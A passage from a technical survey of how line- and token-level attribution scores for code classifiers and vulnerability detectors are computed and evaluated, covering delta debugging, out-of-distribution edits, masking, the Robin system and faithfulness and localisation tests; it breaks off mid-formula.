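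Suneja and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, because a 1-minimal program may contain the bug when the smallest sufficient program doesn't. The measure can also be too low, because a detector may respond both to a bug and to a harmless pattern that often accompanies it. If either is sufficient, delta debugging may keep the pattern and discard the bug. The measure then counts the bug as missed, although the detector would have flagged it without the pattern. So a low signal-aware recall is good evidence that a detector raises alarms without the bug, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use the bug at all.

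Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues followed up in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021) by adding reduced programs to the training data, labelled according to whether they still contained the bug. For the graph network, the ratio of signal-aware recall to recall more than doubled on s-bAbI, and the largest gain in the study was a factor of 4.8. Adding the same number of ordinary programs didn't have this effect. On real code, the ratio rose by only 13%. The test also favours this kind of training, because it measures how a detector labels reduced programs and the new examples train it to do that. The gains may therefore partly reflect that practice rather than a better ability to detect bugs in complete functions.

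### Requiring necessity and sufficiency together

*WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) argues that sufficiency alone can point to the wrong code. Its example is a Java method that a graph network correctly names `addItem`. The statement `log("Add item;");` is sufficient for that name, but deleting it from the full method barely changes the probabilities. The fragment `mItems.add();` is both sufficient and necessary, because the network predicts the right name from it alone and predicts `retQueue` without it.

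They therefore define the explanation as the smallest set of tokens that is both sufficient and necessary. They call this set the wheat and the rest of the program the chaff. Their tool tests each statement alone, then every pair and every group of three, until it finds a set that passes both tests. It then deletes or renames parts of those statements as long as the result still passes. A method with 35 statements has 7,175 groups of up to three, so the search is practical only when the explanation is small.

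Wang and colleagues examined four models, including CodeBERT, on tasks such as naming methods, finding misused variables and describing code. In over a million programs, the tool never needed more than three statements. After it trimmed those statements, the wheat averaged 6 to 10 tokens, and in roughly half to three quarters of cases it consisted only of identifiers. For one sorting method, the variable name `swapped` was enough. On the 79,208 programs small enough for an exhaustive search, the search never found anything smaller.

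With the same two tests, delta debugging found the same wheat in fewer than 9% of programs and a larger set in the rest. It works best when adding code to a passing fragment never makes it fail, which was often not the case with these models. In the `addItem` example, it stopped at a fragment with the tokens `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`. Removing any one of them changed the prediction, so the fragment was 1-minimal, although `mItems.add()` alone would have passed.

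Wang and colleagues call the simplification method of Rabin and colleagues flawed, partly because deleting the fragments it found almost never changed a prediction. This is a fair objection to treating those fragments as the reason for the prediction, but it doesn't refute the original finding that they were sufficient. The fragments were also less stable. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with reduced programs in the training data, their own method gave the same answer as before for 93% to 97% of programs, compared with 38% to 46% for the simplification method.

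They also compared the wheat with ordinary attribution scores. The top-scoring half of the tokens contained all of the wheat in only 6% to 16% of programs for SHAP, compared with 51% to 63% for attention. SHAP measures average contributions and isn't designed to find a smallest set, so this doesn't prove that it was wrong.

Requiring both properties also hides whether two lines are redundant or jointly required. Like the Shapley values, the smallest set that passes both tests treats the two cases the same. It contains both lines whether they are two redundant `strcpy` calls or a buffer declaration and a copy that are only sufficient together.

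### Reading a small score

A line can score close to zero because another line does the same job, because deleting it leaves the correct label unchanged, or because the classifier doesn't use the line's meaning. One way to check for the last cause is to change what the code means and see whether the output changes.

In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for models that predict whether a change to a function will introduce a defect. They collected 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes from 22 C and C++ projects. Suppose a programmer replaces `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);`, which prevents a crash when the pointer `p` is null. If the deleted and added code are swapped, the change removes this safety check instead of adding it. A model that relies on what the change does should then be less confident that the change is clean.

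The researchers distorted the code changes in four ways, such as reversing the tags for added and deleted lines or swapping the versions before and after the change. They tested CodeBERT and Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, after training both on the task. No distortion lowered F1 by more than 0.0126. With reversed tags, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.395 to 0.392 and Qwen2.5's from 0.354 to 0.341.

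Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns, but their result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. They also applied two of the four distortions during training, so the models could learn to ignore the scrambled information. F1 is computed over the whole test set, so it can stay the same while individual predictions change in both directions. Most importantly, the models had little performance to lose. About 24% of the changes are defective, so a rule that calls every change defective would get an F1 of 0.38. CodeBERT barely beat that, and Qwen2.5 fell short of it. A model that has learned little about defects will score about the same whether or not its input makes sense.

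In the running example, deleting line 4 lowered the output only from 0.92 to 0.88. We would expect this both from a classifier that follows the value of `x` and from one that responds to any loop near a zero. Changing the line to `x = x - 1;` can distinguish them, because the program then always stops. If the output stays near 0.9, the classifier isn't using what line 4 does. If it drops to 0.1, the classifier does use the line, despite the deletion score of 0.04. But it may only have learned that `x - 1` inside a loop usually means a countdown. Trying `x = x - 1 + 1;`, which never lowers `x`, would help check that.

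## Edited programs the classifier never saw in training

Changing line 4 to `x = x - 1;` produces another ordinary program, and a reader can work out whether it stops. Deleting a line often produces text that isn't a program at all. The classifier still outputs a number, because it accepts any sequence of tokens, and the main objection to deletion scores is about what that number means:

1. We read a line's score as the line's contribution to the prediction.
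2. This reading assumes that the edit removes the line's information and changes nothing else.
3. Deleting a line can also break the syntax, leave variables undeclared and shift all the later code to earlier positions.
4. The classifier learned from intact programs, so its training never determined what it should output for such text.
5. Part of the change in output may therefore come from the strangeness of the edited text.

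Deleting code can produce an input unlike the training data, called an out-of-distribution input. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robin* that when a code classifier's accuracy drops after a deletion, nobody knows whether the missing code or the unfamiliar input caused the drop.

### The edits in the running example

Deleting line 2 leaves `step` undeclared in `x = x - step;`, and deleting line 3 leaves the brace on line 5 unmatched. Neither edited program compiles, so neither has a true label for whether it runs forever, and we can't call the outputs of 0.61 and 0.18 right or wrong.

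Deleting line 1 or line 5 also breaks the program. Only deleting line 4 or line 6 leaves valid code, which still runs forever, and those lines scored 0.04 and 0.00. The two largest scores in the worked example both come from deletions that leave invalid code, which has no label.

How strange an edited program looks to the classifier depends on the training data. A vulnerability detector trained on single functions has seen many names declared in other files, so a missing declaration may look ordinary to it. An unmatched brace is rare in almost any training set. A rough control is to add a stray brace to the otherwise unedited program. If the output falls only from 0.92 to 0.85, the brace probably explains little of line 3's score of 0.74. If the output falls to 0.30, that score is poor evidence about the loop.

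### What the score is supposed to mean

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think the usual objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for one trained model, the change to the input clearly caused the drop. Asking what the model would have done if it had trained on such inputs is asking about a different model. On this view, 0.31 is exactly the effect of deleting line 2.

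Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on things the score isn't meant to explain, such as the random starting weights and the training settings. Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, they replace it with the mask token and subtract the new output from the original. Every score then depends on the output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data.

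This version of the objection is more precise, and one could test it by training the classifier several times with different random seeds. If the copies agree on intact programs but disagree widely once line 2 is missing, the score of 0.31 depends a lot on chance. Agreement wouldn't prove the score reliable, because all the copies could be biased in the same direction.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show such a bias in a classifier of brain scans. It correctly detected a tumor, but after they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image it predicted "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. Researchers call this missingness bias, and they measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each label on edited and on intact inputs:

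D = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of intact inputs that get label c, and q_c is the share of edited inputs that get it. If a classifier labels 50% of the intact programs "non-terminating" but only 20% of the edited ones, D is 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19. If the shares stay the same, D is 0.

This number is harder to interpret for code. Removing a loop can turn a program that runs forever into one that stops, so some shift in the labels would be correct.

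### Why Shapley sampling suffers more

Deleting one line from a 35-line method leaves 97% of the lines. Shapley sampling adds lines in random order, so when a given line is added, the number of other lines already present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 34. On average, half of the other lines are missing, and the chance that at least 32 are present is only 3 in 35. Sridhar and colleagues report that missingness bias is strongly correlated with the share of the input removed.

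In the running example, only 14 of the 64 possible sets of lines form a valid program, counting the empty file. The loop header and its closing brace are on separate lines, so every order of adding lines adds one before the other and produces broken code along the way. Sampling more orders reduces the random error in the average but can't remove a bias shared by most of the runs.

### Keeping the edited code valid

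The most direct response is to allow only edits that compile, as some program-reduction tools do. The edited program then has a true label, at least in principle, but many edits are ruled out. Line 4 uses `step`, so line 2 can be deleted only if line 4 is deleted too. Valid deletions therefore can't show how the 0 on line 2 affects the subtraction, which is why the line matters. Code that compiles can also be atypical, such as a loop with an empty body, which programmers seldom write.

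Deleting whole syntax units, such as the loop on lines 3 to 5, avoids stray braces and needs only a parser. However, the whole loop then gets one score, which doesn't separate the header's effect from the body's. Deleting whole units can also still leave names undeclared, because the declaration of `step` on line 2 is itself a complete syntax unit.

A third approach is to replace the line with plausible code. Replacing line 2 with `int step = 1;` gives a program that always stops, while `int step = read();` gives one that can still run forever, since the user may type 0. Both programs are valid and have labels, but the line's score depends on the replacement, as it does for a masked condition.

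Hase and colleagues compared fill-ins with simpler methods on two text datasets. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the input tokens at random. Because every method removed the same tokens, they treated differences in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar each method's inputs were to the model. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and with a method that makes the network's attention ignore the removed positions. Cutting the tokens out of the text was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method for RoBERTa on film reviews. Averaging over a language model's fill-ins was regularly more than 10 points worse.

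That result counts against fill-ins, but the reason may be that they change the text's meaning rather than that they look strange. If a language model replaces "good" with "bad" in a review, the sentence still looks normal and the classifier may label the new sentence correctly, but its answer no longer matches the original label. Changed meaning and unfamiliar text can both lower accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show which one is responsible.

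### Training the classifier on incomplete inputs

One can also add edited inputs to the training data, rather than make the edits look more like that data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on incomplete inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

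Training on incomplete inputs also changed the scores. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the researchers used random search to find the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The average drop was 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for models trained on incomplete inputs. They attribute such gaps to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to push the confidence to an extreme. But the new training may also have changed which words the models rely on, so unfamiliar inputs may not explain the whole 24-point difference.

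In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) add masks to half of each batch during fine-tuning, the later training on a specific task. For each example in that half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no masks, so a model may forget what the mask token means. Even in pretraining, models like BERT usually see only 12% or 15% of tokens masked.

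To test this, Madsen and colleagues masked every token, which leaves only the length of the text as a clue. A classifier should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after masked fine-tuning. Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on intact text on 16 datasets, but it took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on two artificial datasets were unstable.

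This approach also gives incomplete code a meaningful target. The masked copy keeps the original program's label, so the classifier learns to estimate how likely that label is given the visible lines. With line 2 masked, the correct output is the share that can run forever among all programs matching the visible text, regardless of whether the masked text itself terminates.

Masking lines is better than deleting them when training on edited programs. Suppose a function is vulnerable because of one `strcpy` call. If we delete the call and keep the label "vulnerable", we may create a harmless function and teach the classifier to flag it. A mask at least marks where something is missing. Relabeling each shortened program avoids the false label, but someone has to work out the new labels, and broken code has no correct label.

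The main drawback of retraining is that the scores explain the newly trained classifier. That is fine if this classifier is the one in use, but someone who has to explain an existing detector can't do it with scores from a retrained one.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged, adjusting only its logits. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, R(z) = Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected output for an incomplete input matches the label the model predicted for the complete one. The error function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one, and standard training reliably finds the best values. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed. On medical images, text and tables, the method reduced missingness bias and was often competitive with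 retraining.

This correction would do little for leave-one-line-out scores, because every version of the program lacks one line and so gets roughly the same correction. With a single logit, the correction is a·z + b, which preserves the ranking of the lines if a is positive. It could matter more for Shapley values, which combine runs with different numbers of lines. The correction also pulls every incomplete input toward the original prediction, even when the edit removed the decisive evidence.

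Another option is the retraining test that Pham and colleagues applied to text classifiers, which trains a new model on data with the highest-scoring parts removed. It evaluates a scoring method across a dataset, so it can't correct the score of line 2 in one program. Madsen and colleagues also point out that retraining takes a lot of compute, that the new model isn't the one people want to explain, and that the removal can leak the correct label. The scores depend on the label, so the pattern of gaps can reveal it.

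### *Robin*

Li and colleagues built a system for code classifiers that trains additional networks on incomplete programs and leaves the original classifier unchanged. They started from a case where an existing method's explanation changed when it shouldn't have. They renamed the variables in a program that compares two strings, and its behavior and predicted label stayed the same. However, the method's lists of the five most important features before and after the renaming had only one feature in common.

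*Robin* uses three networks. The first, called the interpreter, selects a program's important features, ten in the main experiments. The other two, called approximators, have the same design as the classifier. One learns to predict the label from the selected features, and the other from the remaining features. Both train on incomplete inputs, so such inputs fall within their training distribution.

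Training alternates between two steps. The approximators first learn to make their own errors, L_s for the selected features and L_u for the rest, as small as possible. The interpreter then changes its selection to minimize

L_s − L_u + L_diff

A good selection makes prediction easy from the chosen features and hard from the others. The last term, L_diff, penalizes the interpreter for choosing different features in two versions of a program that behave identically and get the same predicted label. The system creates these versions by changing aspects of coding style. It then trains the interpreter on numerical blends of original and rewritten programs, a technique called mixup.

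The researchers tested *Robin* on two classifiers. One identifies the author of a C++ program and was right 88.2% of the time on 1,632 files by 204 authors. The other identifies which of 104 programming problems a C program solves and was right 96.7% of the time on a dataset of 52,000 programs. They compared *Robin* with methods including LIME and LEMNA, which fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input, and a heuristic search designed for vulnerability detectors.

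The table shows the percentage of predictions from the selected features alone that matched the classifier's prediction from the whole program. "Classifier" means the original classifier made the prediction from the selected features, and "approximator" means a network trained on such selections made it.

| Method | Author: classifier | Author: approximator | Problem: classifier | Problem: approximator |
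|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| LEMNA | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Heuristic search | 33.3 | 69.6 | 18.8 | 31.6 |
| *Robin* | 13.7 | 92.7 | 20.7 | 83.7 |

For authorship, the features *Robin* selected were enough for the approximator in 92.7% of cases but enough for the original classifier in only 13.7%, well below the heuristic search. The out-of-distribution problem would explain this gap, since the original classifier had never seen a program reduced to ten features. When the researchers replaced the classifier's recurrent layers with simpler, fully connected ones, its figure rose to 63.2%, so the effect seems to depend on the type of network.

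However, the approximator's 92.7% match doesn't prove that the original classifier relied on the selected features. The interpreter processes the whole program before selecting features, and it trains together with the approximator, so its choice of features can encode the label even if the features themselves are weak evidence.

*Robin*'s selected features changed less after a harmless rewrite than those of the other methods. Overlap was measured by dividing the number of features selected both before and after the rewrite by the number selected at either point. *Robin* scored 0.93 for authorship and 0.53 for the programming problems, compared with 0.37 and 0.39 for the heuristic search and less than 0.10 for LIME and LEMNA. With both L_diff and mixup removed, *Robin* still reached 0.91 and 0.49, so most of its stability seems to come from training one interpreter for all programs instead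 of analyzing each program separately. Using one interpreter also makes *Robin* fast. It explained an authorship prediction in 1.7 milliseconds, compared with 166 seconds for the heuristic search.

To measure the effect of unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues removed the least important features and compared the original classifier's accuracy with that of one retrained without them. A large difference suggests that the unfamiliar input made the original classifier less accurate. On the authorship task, the average difference was 0.103 for *Robin* and 0.136 for LEMNA, but choosing features at random gave a slightly lower value than either, 0.099, so a low value doesn't show that an explanation is good. Averaged over both tasks, the difference was 47% smaller for *Robin* than for LEMNA.

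The study didn't include CodeBERT, other pretrained models or graph networks, which many recent detectors use. *Robin* also selects features rather than scoring lines, so it offers one way to avoid the problem but can't directly replace the deletion scores.

### Is a mask token neutral?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether masking avoids creating out-of-distribution inputs. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how small formatting changes affect 50 language models. They mask words in every possible combination to calculate the joint effects of groups of words. They believe that replacing a word with a dedicated mask token removes its meaning without creating out-of-distribution artefacts.

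Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a masking attribution score is valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token of intact text, so they do not learn to represent a missing word. By their argument, the model's output for a masked input is an extrapolation, and any error in it carries over to the score.

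Qin and colleagues didn't test whether their substitutes for a mask token are neutral, which weakens their claim. Most of the models they tested have no mask token, so they used the token for unknown text in Llama 2 and Mistral, and a padding token that also marks the end of a text in many Qwen models. A model may well treat an end marker in the middle of a sentence as a sign that a new text begins, rather than as an absence of information.

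Guide Labs employees wrote the opposing paper, which presents a model the company trained with masks, so they have an interest in its conclusion. But experiments by Hase and colleagues support that conclusion. BERT has a mask token from pretraining, yet it handled masked inputs much better after further training on them, so having a mask token is evidently not enough.

Few code classifiers have been fully trained on the kinds of edited programs that attribution produces. CodeBERT was pretrained on masked code, but only at low masking rates, and most detectors built on it are then trained on intact functions. *DCE-LLM* masks a single condition in the code, which stays close to CodeBERT's pretraining, provided later training hasn't erased its effect, but a Shapley run that masks half of a function does not. Classifiers built on left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5 normally lack this training,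 as do recurrent and graph networks trained from scratch on intact programs.

Masked diffusion models come closest to having seen such programs in training, because they learn to restore text in which anything from none to all of the tokens are masked. The training data for one of them, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, included code. A classifier built on such a model could still lose the ability to handle masked code if its final training used only intact programs. The safest choice for masking scores is a classifier whose final training included masks at the rates the scores require. That training wouldn't validate leave-one-line-out scores, because deleting a line leaves no mask.

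## How line scores are tested

Suppose a detector of vulnerable code receives this fragment:

```
1  char buf[8];
2  // FIXME: check the length
3  strcpy(buf, input);
```

The detector gives a probability of 0.90 for "vulnerable". Deleting the comment on line 2 lowers this to 0.20, while deleting the `strcpy` call on line 3 lowers it only to 0.85, so their leave-one-line-out scores are 0.70 and 0.05. The detector relies on the comment because such comments usually appeared near a flaw in the training data. The scores reflect this reliance correctly, but they don't help find the flaw, since the comment is harmless and the overflow happens on line 3.

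A tool that ignored the classifier and marked every `strcpy` call would find flaws in those calls but give no information about the classifier's prediction. Researchers therefore need two tests. A faithfulness test compares the line scores with the classifier's behavior, and a fault localisation test compares them with lines that people have marked as flawed.

Line scores usually locate a fault well only if the detector relies on the flawed lines and the scores reflect that reliance. A poor localisation result can mean that either condition failed, and the result alone doesn't show which.

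### The deletion test and the keep-only test

Most tests of faithfulness take the highest-scoring parts of the input and measure what happens without them, and what happens when nothing else remains. Let R be the set of top-scoring lines. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses two formulas that follow earlier work by DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = [f(P) − f(P without R)] / f(P)

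sufficiency = [f(P) − f(R alone)] / f(P)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops when the chosen lines are deleted, so a high value means that the prediction depends heavily on those lines. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the chosen lines are kept. Despite the name, a low value is better, because it means that those lines preserve most of the prediction by themselves.

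In the running example, the whole program scored 0.92. Line 3 alone scored 0.40, and lines 2 and 3 together scored 0.80. Suppose deleting both lines lowers the program's score to 0.12.

| Lines in R | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The two sets score almost the same on the deletion test, but the pair scores clearly better on the keep-only test. Larger sets tend to do better on both tests, so methods can be compared fairly only if they all select the same amount of code.

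Leave-one-line-out attribution has a built-in advantage in the deletion test. If R contains one line, its comprehensiveness is that line's deletion score divided by f(P), so the line with the highest deletion score also has the highest comprehensiveness. Another method can tie with leave-one-line-out but never beat it, even on a classifier with random weights. The test repeats the measurement that produced the score, so it can't show whether the measurement was any good. If the stray brace on line 5 caused part of line 3's score of 0.74, the deletion test would count that part as faithfulness.

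The advantage is weaker when R contains several lines. Two redundant `strcpy` calls both have deletion scores of 0, so a harmless line with a score of 0.02 would rank above them, and deleting the top two lines might barely change the prediction. Leave-one-out did worse than relevance propagation on the long film reviews, even though its scores were computed by removing words, as the test also does.

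The choice of replacement can also bias the result. In *Double Trouble*, input marginalization, which uses BERT to replace words, lost its lead once the test stopped using BERT too. The test is less circular if it edits the code differently from the method that produced the scores. For example, scores computed by deleting lines could be tested by masking the top-scoring lines or by keeping only those lines. Both edits still produce unfamiliar inputs, so the out-of-distribution problem remains.

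A planted clue gives a more independent check. One could add the same meaningless comment to most of the vulnerable functions in a training set and to none of the harmless ones, train a detector, and confirm that adding the comment to harmless functions makes the detector flag them as vulnerable. The comment should then be the top-scoring line in those functions. FeatureSHAP's noise tests did the reverse by inserting text known not to matter. A planted comment is probably easier to find than the clues that detectors pick up by accident, so a method that finds the comment could still miss those.

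Roy, Roy and Roy (2026), in *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, used the deletion and keep-only tests to compare CoScoreX, their method for scoring tokens, with six established explainers on four transformer models. CoScoreX combines information about code with a similar meaning and code with the opposite label. It did especially well on the keep-only test, where it found small sets of tokens that preserved the prediction. Roy and colleagues call its overall results "competitive and stable", which is a weaker claim than beating the other six, and they list the reliance on masking-based tests among the study's limitations. They also tested only token scores, and a good token ranking may not give a good line ranking when the scores are added up for each line.

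### Ten explanation methods for vulnerability detectors

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on the same seven detectors, three of which process code as a sequence of tokens and four as a graph. They applied five explanation methods to each type of detector, including a separate version of DeepLift for each. The programs came from SARD, a collection of mostly artificial test cases, and BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from open-source projects. The study explained only the detectors' correct alarms.

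For the sequence detectors, fidelity is a deletion test averaged over T programs:

fidelity = (1/T) Σ [f(x_i) − f(x_i*)]

Here x_i* is program i with its k highest-scoring tokens altered. For localisation, the researchers measured coverage, the share of labelled tokens that the method selected. They distinguished lines that trigger a vulnerability from lines that a programmer changes to fix it.

The table shows results for one detector, SySeVR, on SARD with k = 7. Coverage refers to the lines changed by the fix. Its maximum is below 1 because seven tokens can't always cover all of those lines.

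| Method | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Random choice | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Highest possible coverage | – | 0.86 |

All five methods found tokens that mattered far more to the detector than random tokens did, but none covered much more of the fix than random choice. DeepLift ranked last in fidelity and first in coverage, so fidelity was a poor basis for choosing a method to find bugs.

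Fidelity also varied a lot between datasets. LIME's fidelity for the same detector fell from 0.86 on the other dataset to 0.22 on BigVul, where random choice scored 0.01. This may be partly because real functions are longer and more varied, so changing seven tokens removes less of the evidence. A fidelity of 0.22 can therefore be poor on one dataset and good on another, so scores need to be compared with a random baseline on the same dataset.

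The keep-only test for graph detectors failed in a different way. On BigVul, randomly chosen nodes did well on it but poorly on the deletion test. If a detector flags almost any fragment as vulnerable, every method passes the keep-only test, so Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on the deletion test.

They also tested three of the detectors more directly by masking all the labelled lines at once and measuring the drop in the probability of "vulnerable". This is the closest the study came to line deletion, but it tests lines chosen by their labels instead of ranking every line.

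| Detector | Drop without the triggering lines | Drop without the lines changed by the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| IVDetect | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| TokenLSTM | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In one of their examples, a program allocates 50 bytes for a piece of text and later copies 99 bytes out of it. The copy triggers the error, but the fix changes only the allocation, to 100 bytes. The copying line is identical in the vulnerable and repaired versions, so it is little help to a detector trained to separate the two. Whether the detector's attributions look good then depends on which line the dataset labels as the flaw.

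The detectors hadn't learned a general rule about buffer sizes either. The researchers took 100 correctly flagged programs for each of six types of weakness and repaired them in ways that differed from the fixes in the dataset, such as shortening the copy instead of enlarging the buffer. The detectors recognized only 10% to 32% of these repaired programs as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on the original fixes. Faithful line scores for such a detector should point to the familiar pattern of the original fix, even if a programmer would look at other lines.

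The researchers also made 100 random changes to each program, each affecting one to three tokens or nodes. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of the changes that reversed the prediction touched no flawed line. The detectors are therefore sensitive to irrelevant code, but these percentages are hard to judge without a baseline, because if flawed lines make up a tenth of a program, about nine in ten random single-token changes will miss them anyway.

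Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for evaluating explanations of vulnerability detectors, and that methods that score code by perturbing it are unsuitable too. The evidence supports this for someone who wants to find bugs, but it doesn't show that perturbation scores misrepresent the detectors. A faithful method should produce low coverage when a detector relies on irrelevant code. The study also left out CodeBERT and other pretrained transformers, which most newer detectors use.

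### Measuring localisation

A programmer who reads lines in order of their scores wants to reach a flawed one soon. Top-k accuracy measures how often this happens within the first k lines:

top-k accuracy = (flawed programs with at least one flawed line in the top k) / (all flawed programs)

A related measure, the number of initial false alarms, counts the harmless lines before the first flawed one. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first flawed line. *LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of reading effort across a whole test set: the share of all lines that someone must read to find 20% of the flawed ones, and the share of flawed lines found by reading the top-ranked 1% of the code.

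In the running example, the deletion scores rank the lines in the order 3, 2, 5, 4, 1, 6. The table compares two reasonable choices of the true fault. A programmer would probably fix line 2, where `step` is 0, but Alon and David's training labels for non-termination would mark the loop header on line 3.

| Measure | If the fault is line 2 | If the fault is line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
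| Top-2 accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Initial false alarms | 1 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of the program read | 33% | 17% |

Most datasets treat the lines that a fix removed or changed as the flawed ones. This is practical because version histories record those lines, but programmers often tidy up unrelated code in the same change, and those lines get marked too. When the flaw is a missing check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves no changed line to mark in the old version. *Beyond Fidelity* cites an audit that found labeling errors in 20% to 71% of the entries in real-world vulnerability datasets.

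The value of k also matters. Top-10 accuracy is automatically 100% for a flawed program with ten lines or fewer. In a 50-line function with four flawed lines, even a random ranking would put at least one of them in the top ten about 60% of the time.

Line-DP, an early system of this kind, shows how much code can remain to be read after the lines are ranked. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for finding ordinary bugs in Java files. Its classifier is a logistic regression on how often each token appears in a file, ignoring order. LIME then scores each token for the file being examined. Line-DP takes the 20 tokens that most increase the predicted risk, marks every line that contains at least one, and ranks those lines by how many they contain.

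This mapping is crude because a token gets the same score wherever it occurs. If `step` were a risky token in the running example, Line-DP would mark lines 2 and 4 equally. The classifier can't distinguish the two occurrences either, since it receives only token counts.

On 32 releases of nine Java systems, Line-DP marked an average of 61% of the defective lines and 47% of the clean ones. The median share of defective lines in a defective file was only 1.2% to 2.5%. In a 1,000-line file with 20 defective lines, these rates would mark about 12 defective lines and 461 clean ones, so fewer than 3% of the marked lines would contain a defect. The top 20% of the ranked code contained 27% of the defective lines, compared with about 20% for a random order. Line-DP did significantly better than six alternatives, including two tools that check code against fixed rules, but a programmer using it would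 still have read 16 clean lines before reaching the first defective one.

### Finding biases in the data

Newer studies mostly use transformers and test them on BigVul, which contains 188,636 functions, 10,900 of them labelled vulnerable. In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) examined LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT. They scored its tokens with integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along the way. They summed the token scores in each line and counted a line as contributing if the total was positive.

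LineVul correctly flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test set. In those 937 functions, 62% of the flawed lines had positive totals and 38% did not. A function with several flawed lines may have some of each, so this share of lines doesn't support Al Debeyan and colleagues' inference that 38% of the predictions were not based on the flawed lines. The 62% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless lines had positive totals, because a method that gave every line a positive score would reach 100%.

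In 39% of the correctly flagged functions, at least one comment line had a positive total, like the comment in the three-line example. This was a reason to suspect the data. The researchers removed all comments, added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions as harmless examples, and dropped functions that had differed from their repaired versions only in the comments. This left 7,716 vulnerable functions.

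On the cleaned dataset, LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of flawed lines with positive totals rose from 62% to 68%. Some of the improvement may come from an easier test, because the cleaning removed functions that no detector could have labelled correctly from the code. The researchers did use the scores to find real errors in the dataset. But a positive total for a comment doesn't prove that LineVul's prediction depended on it. Deleting the comment and running the detector again would test that directly.

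While examining the scores for missed vulnerabilities, the researchers found that 69% of the flawed lines in BigVul come after LineVul's 512-token limit. Replacing CodeBERT with a model that accepts longer inputs raised recall from 88% to 93% on the original data but didn't change F1 on the cleaned data. Lines after the limit can't get any credit, so the 69% figure is hard to reconcile with the 62% of flawed lines that had positive totals, unless the 62% excluded those lines or was averaged over functions.

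Marchetto (2024), in *Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?*, found a similar mismatch with SHAP and two detectors of vulnerable Java code, one recurrent and one transformer-based. The code that influenced the detectors only partly matched the statements that security fixes removed. In one Java method, the words "Too" and "many elements" raised the score for "vulnerable", while a check for a negative number lowered it.

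Marchetto averages the token scores in a statement, which can favor a short line with one influential token. LineVul's analysis adds them up, which favors long lines. One of Marchetto's two selection rules marks any statement whose score is at least 60% of the average statement score. If every statement in a method had the same positive score, this rule would mark the whole method. These choices affect the localization result even when the detector and the SHAP values stay the same.

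### How far detectors rely on flawed lines

Pintore and colleagues, who found the flagged function whose most influential lines were next to the flaw, measured this mismatch without a cutoff for important lines. They add up the token scores in each line and rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1. If r_l is the rescaled score of line l, and g_l is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other, the detection alignment is

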